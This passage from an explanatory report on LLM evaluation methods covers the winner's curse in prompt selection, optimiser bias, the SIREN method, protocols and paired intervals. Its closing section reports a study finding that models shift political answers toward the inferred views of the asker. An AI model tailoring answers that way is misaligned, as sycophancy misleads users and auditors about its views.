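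In about one in five pairs of models, the two baselines disagreed about which model gained more from step-by-step prompting. The main reason is that many models write out their reasoning even when told not to, so step-by-step prompting has less to add. On GSM8K, models told to answer without reasoning still wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%.

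The table shows how many points per chosen model a team loses when it chooses under a baseline other than the one it deploys with. The last column gives the average gain of the best third of the models, for scale.

| Benchmark | Chose under forced, deployed with requested | Gain of the best possible third |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.80 | 68.93 |
| MATH-500 | 13.08 | 56.01 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.98 | 26.47 |

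The opposite mistake, choosing with requested answers and deploying with forced ones, lost 2.42 to 3.00 points on these benchmarks. Part of the MATH-500 loss comes from one model with unusual forced answers, and without that model the loss falls to 9.58 points. The figures also apply to deciding which models should get step-by-step reasoning, so they don't show how much a team would lose when picking a single best model.

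A team that has only forced-baseline results can correct them by multiplying each model's gain by $1 - w$, where $w$ is the share of its requested answers that run long. For example, a model with a forced gain of 40 points and a $w$ of 0.75 has a corrected gain of 10. A model with a forced gain of 25 and a $w$ of 0.1 has a corrected gain of 22.5, so it becomes the better choice. The correction cut the loss against the best possible choice from 13.2 to 0.8 points on MATH-500 and from 9.8 to 2.4 on GSM8K. It did not help on HotpotQA, where answer length is a poor sign of reasoning because correct answers are often long names.

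When a team does not yet know how it will deploy its models, Ariel and colleagues recommend splitting the pilot's direct-answer calls equally between the two baselines, which takes no extra calls. They judged each pilot by its loss in the deployment where it did worse, and the split pilot beat both single-baseline pilots on all four benchmarks. On GSM8K, it lost 1.83 points, compared with 2.78 for the better single-baseline pilot.

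## Why the winning prompt's pilot score is too high

The winning prompt's pilot score usually overstates how well the prompt will do on new items. Each pilot score depends partly on luck, because some items happen to suit some prompts, and the highest score is likely to be partly due to good luck. Statisticians call this effect the *winner's curse*.

Suppose two prompts would each get 60% right on an unlimited supply of items, and the pilot independently gives each a score of 55% or 65% with equal chance. Each score is correct on average. The higher score is 55% only when both prompts score 55%, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 65%, so it averages 62.5%. An evaluator who always reports the higher score will overstate accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on average.

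The name comes from auctions. When several bidders estimate the value of something worth the same to all of them, the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated it most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example with ten bidders, one of whom has a perfect estimate. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, suppose a pilot compares a benchmark's official template, whose accuracy is already known from a large run, with nine equally good new prompts. If the new prompts' scores are noisy and their errors are independent, the official template will almost always lose.

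Greedy decoding doesn't prevent the winner's curse, because it removes run-to-run variance but not the error from sampling items. With sampled decoding, a prompt can also score too high because of lucky random draws. In the earlier 100-item example, reruns of one prompt had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so an evaluator who ran that prompt eight times and reported the best run would overstate its score by about 5.7 points on average.

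### Eight equally good prompts

Suppose eight prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the evaluator tests them on 50 pilot items. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/50}$, or 6.9 points. The highest of eight independent draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.42, so the winning prompt's pilot score will typically be about 1.42 × 6.9 = 9.9 points too high, and the evaluator would report about 70%.

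This assumes that the eight errors are independent, but prompts tested on the same items share some of their error. For example, an easy set of items raises all eight scores together. The shared error doesn't affect which prompt wins and averages out to zero over many pilots, so only the part that differs between prompts causes the bias. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the part that differs has a standard deviation of 6.9 × √0.5 = 4.9 points, and the winner's score is about 7.0 points too high.

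With 200 items, the standard error falls to 3.5 points. The overstatement is then 4.9 points if the errors are independent and 3.5 points if their correlation is 0.5.

In general, if $K$ equally good prompts have scores with standard error $\sigma$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{average overstatement} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_K$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. The table applies the formula to prompts with a true accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.5. The last row could be a pilot of 20 prompts at three decoding settings each, since every combination counts as a separate candidate.

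| Candidates | $m_K$ | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidate prompts. Going from 8 to 60 prompts raises it by about 60%. Using four times as many items halves it.

An evaluator can estimate the overstatement for correlated prompts from the pilot results. If two prompts get different marks on a share $f$ of the $n$ items, then $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is about $\sqrt{f/(2n)}$. In the eight-prompt example, a correlation of 0.5 means two prompts differ on 24% of items. If they differed on only 10%, the overstatement with 50 items would be 4.5 points instead of 7.0.

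### When the prompts really differ

If some prompts are better than others, the winner probably earned part of its lead. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and $e = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$ the standard deviation of the luck that differs between them. The share of the variation in scores that reflects real quality, called the *reliability*, is

$$\lambda = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

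and the formula in *Decision System Engineering* for the average overstatement becomes

$$e\sqrt{1-\lambda}\;m_K$$

When $\lambda$ is 0, the prompts are equally good and this is the same as the earlier formula. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the overstatement disappears.

Suppose $s$ is 2.4 points, the earlier rough figure for changes in layout. With eight prompts and 50 items, $e$ is 4.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.19. The winner scores about 7.8 points above the average of the eight, but only 1.5 of those points are real. With 200 items, $\lambda$ rises to 0.49 and the winner leads the average by 4.9 points, of which 2.4 are real.

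The same share, $\lambda = 0.49$, gives a correction called *shrinkage*. If the eight prompts average 60% on 200 items and the winner scores 67%, a better estimate of the winner's accuracy is 60 + 0.49 × 7, or about 63.4%. In practice the evaluator has to estimate $\lambda$ by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance of the scores, and eight scores give only a rough estimate.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between options in randomised experiments, notes that researchers have measured the winner's curse in different ways. Suppose two prompts have true accuracies of 60% and 63%, and the weaker one wins the pilot with a score of 67%. That score is 7 points above the winner's own accuracy and 4 points above the better prompt's accuracy. The 7-point error matters to someone deploying the winner, while the 4-point error matters to someone estimating the model's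 best performance. Retesting the winner on new items would give about 60%, which understates that best performance.

### How much optimised prompts lose on new items

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 automatically edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the items used to guide the editing, but 5.2 points on test items. The gap was small on MMLU (2.9 against 2.6 points) and larger on the other benchmarks (15.0 against 8.9).

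Small selection sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their scores on 120 new items differed by 8.3 points. At that accuracy, a score on 24 items has a standard error of nearly 10 points, so the tie gave little information about which prompt was better.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in more detail by having models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The software scored these on a fixed set of selection items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang call this rule greedy acceptance, but *keep-if-better* is a clearer name because the rule is unrelated to greedy decoding. After 20 rounds, they compared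 the final instruction's score on the selection items with its accuracy on 600 held-out items.

The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and analysis plan before running the main study. The study used two small models, the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types. In Banking77, it sorts customer messages into 77 types. The third task is GSM8K. The table gives averages over eight runs. The first three columns of numbers show how far the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy, and the last two show how much held-out accuracy improved over the starting instruction.

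| Model and task | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 64 items | Excess, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so a researcher looking only at the selection score would have reported a large improvement that did not exist.

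The formulas roughly fit this pattern. Using 16 times as many items should cut the bias to a quarter if the candidates are equally good, and to as little as a sixteenth if their real differences are much larger than the noise. The excess fell by a factor of 4 to 5 on GSM8K and Banking77, where the rewrites helped little, and by a factor of about 12 to 13 on TREC, where they helped a lot. The formulas are only a guide because they assume fresh items for each choice, whereas the loops reused the same items.

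The bias was large partly because most of the rewrites lowered accuracy. In separate runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, the first rewrite of the one-sentence starting instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. If a rewrite lowers true accuracy by 5 points and the noise in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 5 points, the loop will accept it 16% of the time. When accepted, such a rewrite will appear to raise accuracy by about 2.6 points on average, although it actually lowers it by 5.

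Reusing the selection items may also limit the damage. Once an instruction scores high by luck, later candidates have to beat that score on the same items, so the loop accepts fewer of them. When Hu and Tang drew fresh selection items every round in one TREC setting, the loop accepted twice as many changes but ended with a smaller real gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3. They ran each method only three times.

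### Automatic prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang found the same bias in two popular prompt optimisers. GEPA rewrites an instruction by having a model reflect on its failures, and returns the version with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout the search. MIPROv2 proposes a set of instructions at the start and searches among them. The newer Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions. The table compares, in points, the improvement implied by the validation scores with the real improvement on 600 held-out items.

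| Optimiser and task | Validation gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Validation gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

A larger validation set made the reported gain more accurate in every row, but it didn't always produce a better prompt. GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256, probably because it had a fixed number of model calls, and scoring each rewrite on fewer items let it try many more of them. MIPROv2 searched among nearly the same instructions in both cases, and on TREC its real gain doubled with the larger set.

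The bias was especially misleading when the starting prompt was already good. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from a strong prompt, using 16 validation items. The validation scores implied a gain of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

These results concern the scores that the optimisers use internally. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the bias doesn't apply to them. Hu and Tang tested only instructions for fairly small models on tasks with automatic marking, and they note that agent tasks with random outcomes would add more noise.

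### Stricter rules for accepting a prompt

A natural remedy is to require stronger evidence before accepting a new prompt, and Hu and Tang tried three ways of doing this. With a significance test, they accepted the best rewrite only if it beat the current instruction at the 5% level. With *select-then-confirm*, they chose the best rewrite on half of the selection items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With a calibrated threshold, they used earlier pilot runs to estimate how often rewrites help, and accepted a change only if its expected real effect was positive.

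None of the rules reliably beat keep-if-better over a whole run. With 16 items, final held-out accuracy was on average 2.1 points lower with the calibrated threshold than with keep-if-better, and 1.6 points lower with select-then-confirm, although chance could explain either difference. The significance test rarely accepted a rewrite. That was harmless on Banking77, where rewrites didn't help, but on TREC it missed 7.4 points of real gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

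The rules did help with single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average keep-if-better decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the calibrated threshold did about 0.8 points better. An ordinary pilot chooses once from a fixed list, which is more like a single decision than a 20-round loop, so a stricter rule might improve its choice slightly. But the winning score would still need correcting, since select-then-confirm's final selection scores were 10 to 18 points too high in the runs with 16 items.

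### Scoring the winner on fresh items

The simplest way to correct the reported score is to test the winning prompt on items that weren't used to choose it. Hu and Tang compared several ways to estimate how much a loop had improved on its starting instruction. The table covers 151 runs with 16 selection items, in which the real gain averaged 6.2 points. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random error.

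| Method | Extra answers | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the selection items | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection gain with shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Testing the starting and current instructions on 64 fresh items took 128 extra answers, a tenth as many as the loop had already used. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, as large as the average gain. A measured gain of 6 points would therefore be weak evidence of any real improvement. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

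Shrinkage nearly removed the average bias without any extra answers, but only because its errors on different tasks cancelled out. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. In individual settings, the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage is therefore useful as a warning when no new items are available, but it can't replace testing on new items.

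A large held-out set gives a good measure of the gain that remains. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) chose a prompt on 24 validation tasks and then ran it on 500 held-out tasks from topics not used in the search. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.702 with the starting prompt to 0.781 with the chosen one. This gain was smaller than the one on the validation tasks, and the paper attributes the difference to choosing on a small sample with a noisy judge. The chosen prompt did worse than the starting prompt on 147 of the 500 tasks.

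### SIREN

A single held-out set leaves fewer items for choosing the prompt, and its result depends on which items happen to end up in it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called *SIREN* that uses each item for both purposes, though never both within the same split. It works in five steps:

1. The evaluator finishes the prompt search and freezes a shortlist of prompts. In the main experiments, the shortlist had 6 or 10 prompts.
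2. The model answers a separate pool of items under every prompt on the shortlist. The search must not have used any of these items.
3. The software splits the pool at random into two halves. It scores every prompt on one half and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the same softmax formula that turns a model's raw scores into token probabilities.
4. It scores every prompt on the other half and takes the weighted average of these scores. It then repeats steps 3 and 4 with new random splits, ten in all, and averages the results.
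5. It calculates a margin of error with a *bootstrap*, a method that simulates how much the result would change with a different sample of items.

Suppose the shortlist has two prompts. On the scoring half of one split, prompt A gets 40% and prompt B gets 30%. On the other half, A gets 36% and B gets 33%. An evaluator who scored both prompts on the whole pool would choose A and report 38%. With a single held-out test, the evaluator would choose A on the scoring half and report its 36% from the other half. SIREN's main setting weights A's held-out score by 0.525 and B's by 0.475, which gives 34.6% for this split.

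The soft weights make the margin of error more reliable. If the software gave all the weight to the winner, two nearly tied prompts could swap places from one split to the next, and the standard calculation would not account for this variation. In simulations with two prompts of similar quality, 95% margins of error contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time when the software picked a single winner, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with soft weights.

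The bootstrap computes each item's contribution to the final estimate, through both the held-out scores and the item's effect on the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers and adds them up, repeating this 2,000 times in the main experiments. The spread of the totals gives the margin of error, without new model answers or another prompt search.

### SIREN against reporting the winner

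Zhang and colleagues first simulated the winner's curse on 500 items, using prompts that all had a true accuracy of 59.6%. Reporting the best score overstated accuracy by 1.5 points with 3 prompts, 3.1 with 10 and 4.0 with 50. SIREN's bias was never more than 0.3 points.

The bias can also produce a false ranking when one developer tries more prompts than another. In the same simulation, two systems had identical accuracy, but one developer tried 50 prompts and the other tried 3. When each reported its best score, the developer who tried 50 prompts had the higher score 94% of the time.

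They then tuned prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using two search methods and four search budgets, which makes 176 combinations. The table compares four ways of reporting the tuned score. "Common reference" is the average distance, in points, from a value calculated with SIREN's weighting rule. "Own target" is the average distance, also in points, from what each method is meant to estimate.

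| Method | Common reference | Own target |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the whole pool | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| One held-out half | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| Repeated splits, always picking the winner | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Judged against the common reference, SIREN looks about eight times more accurate than reporting the best score. In 167 of the 176 combinations, it also agreed with the reference about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt, compared with 109 for the best score. When each method is judged against its own target, the two are about equally accurate, and each was right 165 times about whether tuning had beaten the default.

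Much of the gap in the first column arises because SIREN estimates something other than the winning prompt's accuracy. Its main setting uses a softmax temperature of 1 with scores written as fractions, so a prompt that scores 0.40 gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 0.30. With ten prompts in that range, every weight would be close to 10%, so the reference is close to the average accuracy of the whole shortlist. The best prompt can be better than that average, and the comparison counts this real advantage as error. For a team that will deploy the winning prompt, SIREN's score at this setting may be too low.

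The size of the difference depends on how much the shortlisted prompts vary. In a check on law questions with one model and repeated searches, SIREN's weighted rule scored 0.8 points lower on new items than the single prompt the search returned. A lower softmax temperature would put more weight on the best prompts and reduce this difference, but would also bring back some of the problem with near-ties.

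The 0.22 for reporting the best score is probably too favourable. Zhang and colleagues treated the observed marks as if they covered all possible items, so any luck in those marks did not count as error. With a pool of about 1,250 items, ten equally good prompts at 30% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives an overstatement of about 1.4 points. The true figure for their experiments probably lies between these two figures, because some of the shortlisted prompts really were better than others.

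The winner's curse applies to decoding settings too. Zhang and colleagues also compared 18 temperatures between 0.1 and 1.8 on short programming tasks, kept the ten that scored best on 100 tasks, and reported scores on 64 others. The best score on those 64 tasks was on average 2.6 points above the common reference, while SIREN's average was within 0.1 points of it. The same caution about targets applies, since the reference again uses soft weights.

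Estimating scores from fewer answers doesn't remove the bias either. Zhang and colleagues used PromptEval to estimate the best prompt's score, though its developers did not design it for that task. The estimate was far too low with 5% of the answers and approached the ordinary best score as the share rose to 100%.

### What each remedy costs

Fang and colleagues recommend dividing the labelled items into three parts. In the *explore* stage, researchers use 10% to 20% of the items to write prompts, read errors and revise as often as they like. In the *select* stage, they fix the list of candidates and compare them all on another 40% to 60%. They make no more changes after seeing those results. In the *evaluate* stage, they run the winner once on the remaining 20% to 30% and report that score.

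A simpler design uses one pilot set for both writing and choosing prompts, and one held-out set for the report. Like the design with separate sets for writing and choosing, it gives an unbiased score for the winning prompt. Separate sets mainly improve the choice, because the items used to adjust a prompt don't count toward its score when prompts are compared.

The table compares the designs for eight prompts and 500 labelled items, with a true accuracy of 60%. The simple design uses 200 pilot items and 300 held-out ones. The three-stage design uses 75, 275 and 150, and assumes that each prompt runs only once in the explore stage. The repeated-split design assumes that the evaluator wrote the prompts without using any of the 500 items.

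| Design | Model answers | Standard error of the reported score |
|---|---|---|
| One held-out set | 1,900 | 2.8 points |
| Explore, select, evaluate | 2,950 | 4.0 points |
| Repeated splits | 4,000 | about 2 points |

Repeated splits require the most answers, because the model must answer every item with every prompt, but they make the best use of scarce labels. They suit an evaluation in which experts mark the items by hand and the model's answers are easy to generate. If each answer takes a lot of time or compute, as with an agent that works for an hour on each task, one held-out set is the better choice. Increasing the number of splits requires no further answers, but the benefit soon shrinks. In the SIREN simulations, going from one split to five narrowed the margin of error by 22%, and going from five to ten narrowed it by only another 4%.

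The three-stage design has the largest error here because only 150 items count towards the final score. The small final stage hardly matters on a benchmark with thousands of items, since 20% of 10,000 items gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. On a small benchmark, an evaluator might keep the explore stage to a few dozen items and move the rest to the final stage.

*Nested cross-validation* is an alternative that takes more computation. It repeats the entire prompt search on different parts of the data and tests each winning prompt on the part left out. Zhang and colleagues needed 20 complete searches to do this for one model on the law questions, and got 32.4%, against 32.7% for SIREN, which needs only one search. Fang and colleagues argue that nested cross-validation adds little when researchers choose from a fixed list of prompts, because the model doesn't change and will normally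 give the same greedy answer to a question however the data is split. It is more useful for measuring how well a search method works on average, since each repeated search can produce a different prompt.

All of these remedies fail if the evaluator sees the held-out result and then uses the same items to choose another prompt. Suppose the winner does worse than expected on 300 held-out items, and the evaluator tries another prompt on the same 300 and reports the better score. If the two prompts are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reported score is about 1.1 points too high on average. With eight such prompts, the excess is about 2.8 points, not much less than the 3.5 points from choosing among eight prompts on a 200-item pilot.

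## Writing the protocol and checking someone else's

A protocol is a dated document in which the evaluator records every choice before the main run. It stops the evaluator from adjusting the analysis to suit the results, and it gives readers something to check the published report against.

Suppose a team is choosing between two models for a product that will use the same prompt whichever model wins. Model A is a commercial model that accepts no temperature setting, and Model B is an open model that the team runs itself. The benchmark has 800 short-answer items. The team's protocol might look like this:

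| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity to estimate | Each model's accuracy with one shared prompt |
| Items | 200 for the pilot and 600 for reporting, split at random within each task type |
| Candidate prompts | The official template and four others, all written out in full |
| Selection rule | Keep the official template unless another prompt beats it by at least two points for both models |
| Decoding | A: provider's defaults at high effort. B: its developer's recommended temperature of 0.7 |
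| Length limit | 32,000 tokens including reasoning; an answer that reaches the limit counts as wrong |
| Answers per item | One for each prompt |
| Analysis | Paired difference with a 95% interval, and the gap under each of the five prompts |

Under this selection rule, a prompt that helps only one model can't become the shared prompt.

Smaller choices belong in the protocol too. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions* (2026) ranks eight model variants by how consistently they repeat their answers, then audits its own ranking. The audit found four further results that depended on undocumented choices, including the timeout after which a slow model counted as unavailable and whether to judge stability by an absolute or a relative tolerance. Any of these choices could change a headline result even if the models' outputs stayed the same. The team comparing A and B should therefore also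 write down its timeout, its number of retries and how it will mark refusals.

### The paired interval

The pilot is a *paired comparison*, in which both models answer the same 200 items and the team subtracts B's mark from A's on each one. The difference is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 if both get the same mark. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.45, and their average is the gap between the two models' scores.

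In the main run, A gets 426 of the 600 reporting items right (71%) and B gets 408 (68%). The models receive the same mark on 478 items, while A alone is right on 70 and B alone on 52. The standard error of the 3-point gap is $0.45/\sqrt{600}$, or 1.84 points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.6 to 6.6 points. The data are compatible with anything from a small lead for B to a lead of more than six points for A.

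The standard deviation depends almost entirely on how often the models disagree. Hu and Tang write the variance of the per-item difference as

$$v = q - \Delta^2$$

where $q$ is the share of items with different marks and $\Delta$ is the gap. Here $q$ is 122/600, or 0.203, and $\Delta^2$ is 0.0009, so $v$ is 0.202 and its square root is 0.45. In their own runs, comparing prompts for one model, $v$ was between about 0.03 and 0.2, and 600 held-out items gave a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points.

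If the team had treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of items, item difficulty would not have cancelled out. The standard error would have been 2.7 points and the interval −2.2 to 8.2.

### How many items the comparison needs

The team can calculate before the main run whether 600 items are enough. *Power* is the chance that a real gap of a given size will produce an interval that excludes zero, and researchers often aim for 80%. To detect a gap of 3 points with that power, the team needs

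$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.45}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}760$$

items. The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 is the point on a standard bell curve with 80% of the curve below it. With 600 items, the power is only 37%, so the team would miss a real 3-point gap more often than it found one. The smallest gap it could detect with 80% power is about 5.1 points. Detecting 1.5 points would take four times as many items as detecting 3, or about 7,060.

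The requirement of 1,760 items is itself an estimate. If two models disagree on 20% of 200 pilot items, the true disagreement rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 26%, so the requirement could be anywhere from about 1,280 to 2,250 items. A cautious team would plan for the higher figure.

If no more items exist, sampling more answers per item can help, because Wang's results suggest that randomness in the answers can account for four fifths of the variance of a difference between models. In that case, five answers per item would reduce the number of items needed to about 640. Otherwise the team can accept that it can't separate models less than five points apart, and write in the protocol that price or speed will decide a close result. It should not add items in batches and stop as soon as the interval excludes zero, because each extra check raises the probability of declaring a winner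 by chance.

### The prompt range beside the interval

The interval of −0.6 to 6.6 covers the uncertainty from having these items and not others. It says nothing about what would happen with a different prompt, so the team also runs the other four prompts on the reporting items. This doesn't break the freeze, because the team has already fixed both the list and the headline prompt. The results might be:

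| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official template | 71.0 | 68.0 | +3.0 |
| Short, plain prompt | 69.5 | 68.5 | +1.0 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 72.0 | 67.0 | +5.0 |
| Strict format | 66.5 | 68.0 | −1.5 |
| Worked examples | 70.0 | 66.5 | +3.5 |

The report should give the interval and the range separately: "A led by 3.0 points (95% interval −0.6 to 6.6). Across five prompts, the lead ranged from −1.5 to +5.0." Merging them into one wider interval would hide how much of the uncertainty comes from the items and how much from the wording. The report should also state the number of prompts, since the range tends to widen as the evaluator tries more.

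The table also shows why the selection rule matters. A team that chose its headline result after seeing the data could report only the step-by-step prompt, where A leads by 5 points. At the same standard deviation, the interval for that lead is 1.4 to 8.6, which looks like a clear win for A.

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) varies the prompt, the order of the answer options and the random seed, and reports each model's mean, minimum and maximum scores. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, Yi-1.5 34B scored between 60.6% and 71.1%, and Llama-3 70B between 68.8% and 72.4%. A leaderboard of best scores would show the two models about one point apart, although their worst scores differ by about eight points.

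They left one of the ten prompts out of their MMLU-Pro and AGIEval ranges because it sharply lowered every model's accuracy. Including it would have widened the ranges. They report the omission and print the prompt, so readers can judge the choice for themselves.

They also report a *consistency rate*, the share of pairs of answers to the same item that match. It works like PromptSensiScore but compares answers instead of their scores, so it also falls when a model switches from one wrong answer to another. Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B had similar consistency rates across prompts on MMLU-Pro (72% and 70.8%), but Llama-3.1 70B's mean accuracy was 6.6 points higher.

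### A model disclosure paragraph

Most of the protocol fits into one paragraph of the published report. For the invented comparison, it could read:

> We compared Model A (version 2026-09-14, through its developer's interface) with Model B (open weights, revision 3, on our own server) from 2 to 6 November 2026. We tried only five prompts and print them all in full. We drew 200 of the benchmark's 800 items for the pilot, at random within each task type, and used the other 600 only for the results below. Our rule, dated 28 October, was to keep the official template unless another prompt beat it by at least two points for both models, and none did. Model A accepts no temperature setting, so we used its default sampling at high effort. We ran Model B at temperature 0.7 and confirmed in our server logs that the setting took effect. Both models could write up to 32,000 tokens per answer, including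 reasoning. Three of Model A's answers and eight of Model B's reached this limit, and we marked them wrong. Each model answered each item once per prompt. According to the provider's records, Model A itself answered every request. Model A scored 71.0% and Model B 68.0%, a gap of 3.0 points (95% interval −0.6 to 6.6, paired over 600 items). Across the five prompts, the gap ranged from −1.5 to +5.0 points. We publish every answer and mark.

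The sentence about the provider's records is there because a request can go to a different model from the one it names. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article on independent tests of Claude Fable 5, reports that Anthropic's software screened each prompt for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's own apps, including the Claude Code tool that some evaluators used, automatically sent flagged prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so an evaluator who saved only the answers could have credited them to the wrong model.

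Claude Fable 5 is also one of the models that reject a request to turn reasoning off, according to the developer 3h4x (2026) in *Claude Fable 5*. An evaluator who deletes that setting to make the script run will get answers with reasoning and has to state this in the report.

### Auditing a study with one template and a 512-token limit

A reader auditing a paper can check it for each element of the disclosure paragraph. If one is missing, the reader can consider in which direction the omission could bias the result and whether the bias could be large enough to matter.

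Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, small models beat large ones by an average of 28.4 points. Hakim then told seven of the models to answer those problems briefly. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Hakim concludes that large models introduce errors by writing too much.

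The methods appendix specifies greedy decoding, identical templates for all 31 models, and a limit of 512 output tokens. The gap therefore can't come from giving some models individually tuned prompts or from running small and large models at different temperatures. Rounding noise is also unlikely to explain an average gain of 26 points.

The length limit is harder to dismiss. Answers that the extraction script can't read count as wrong, and Hakim doesn't report how many answers reached 512 tokens. The large models' median answer was 197 tokens long, so most finished well inside the limit, but the median doesn't show how many of the longest answers were cut off. An instruction to be brief could raise the score just by letting answers with sound reasoning finish within the limit.

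The brief prompts also changed the format. For multiple choice, the ordinary template contains only the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief version asks for the letter and one sentence of explanation. Part of the gain could therefore come from answers that were easier for the script to parse. On GSM8K, the printed search pattern matches a number directly after "answer is", "equals" or an equals sign. In the duck-egg problem, a model might write "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" and then "9 × 2 = $18". The dollar sign would prevent a match on 18, so the script would extract 9 instead.

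Hakim checked 200 random answers by hand and found that the script had read 98.5% of them correctly. This is good evidence about the 46,035 answers as a whole, but the main result rests on a small part of them, the large models' answers to the 115 problems. The appendix counts 11 large models, but its list contains only four with at least 70 billion parameters, so a random 200 would include only about two to six of these answers.

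The way Hakim chose the problems probably also inflated the 26-point gain. Suppose a model gets 60% of a group of items right under any prompt, but which items it gets right varies at random from prompt to prompt. On the items it missed under one prompt, it scores 0% with that prompt and about 60% with a second prompt that is no better. Real models miss many of the same items under every prompt, so the effect would be smaller, but some of the gain would probably have appeared with any new wording. Greedy decoding hides this, because rerunning the original prompt reproduces the same mistakes.

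Some of the subgroup results also come from very few problems. Hakim reports that large models overtook small ones by 7.7 points on GSM8K once they answered briefly, but that result covers 13 problems, so the lead equals one problem.

A reader can conclude that the plain template understates what the large models could do on these problems, but the appendix doesn't establish that long answers caused the errors. Hakim could test this by counting cut-off answers, rerunning them with a longer limit, and adding a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for short answers. Hakim acknowledges that greedy decoding may overstate the effect and recommends repeating the test with sampling.

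### Auditing a test of political bias

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether six widely used models change their political answers to suit the person asking. They asked the models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, each in three ways: with no introduction, with "As a progressive Democrat", and with "As a conservative Republican". With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. With the conservative introduction, the figure fell to between 14% and 43%.

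The main experiment used one answer per question at temperature 1. To check that chance hadn't produced the result, Törnberg and Schimmel ran three more rounds at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0. The table shows the average change in the distance between a model's answers and those of Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1. Positive numbers mean a move away from Democrats.

| Run | Conservative asker | Progressive asker | Difference |
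|---|---|---|---|
| First run, temperature 1 | +0.148 | −0.010 | 0.159 |
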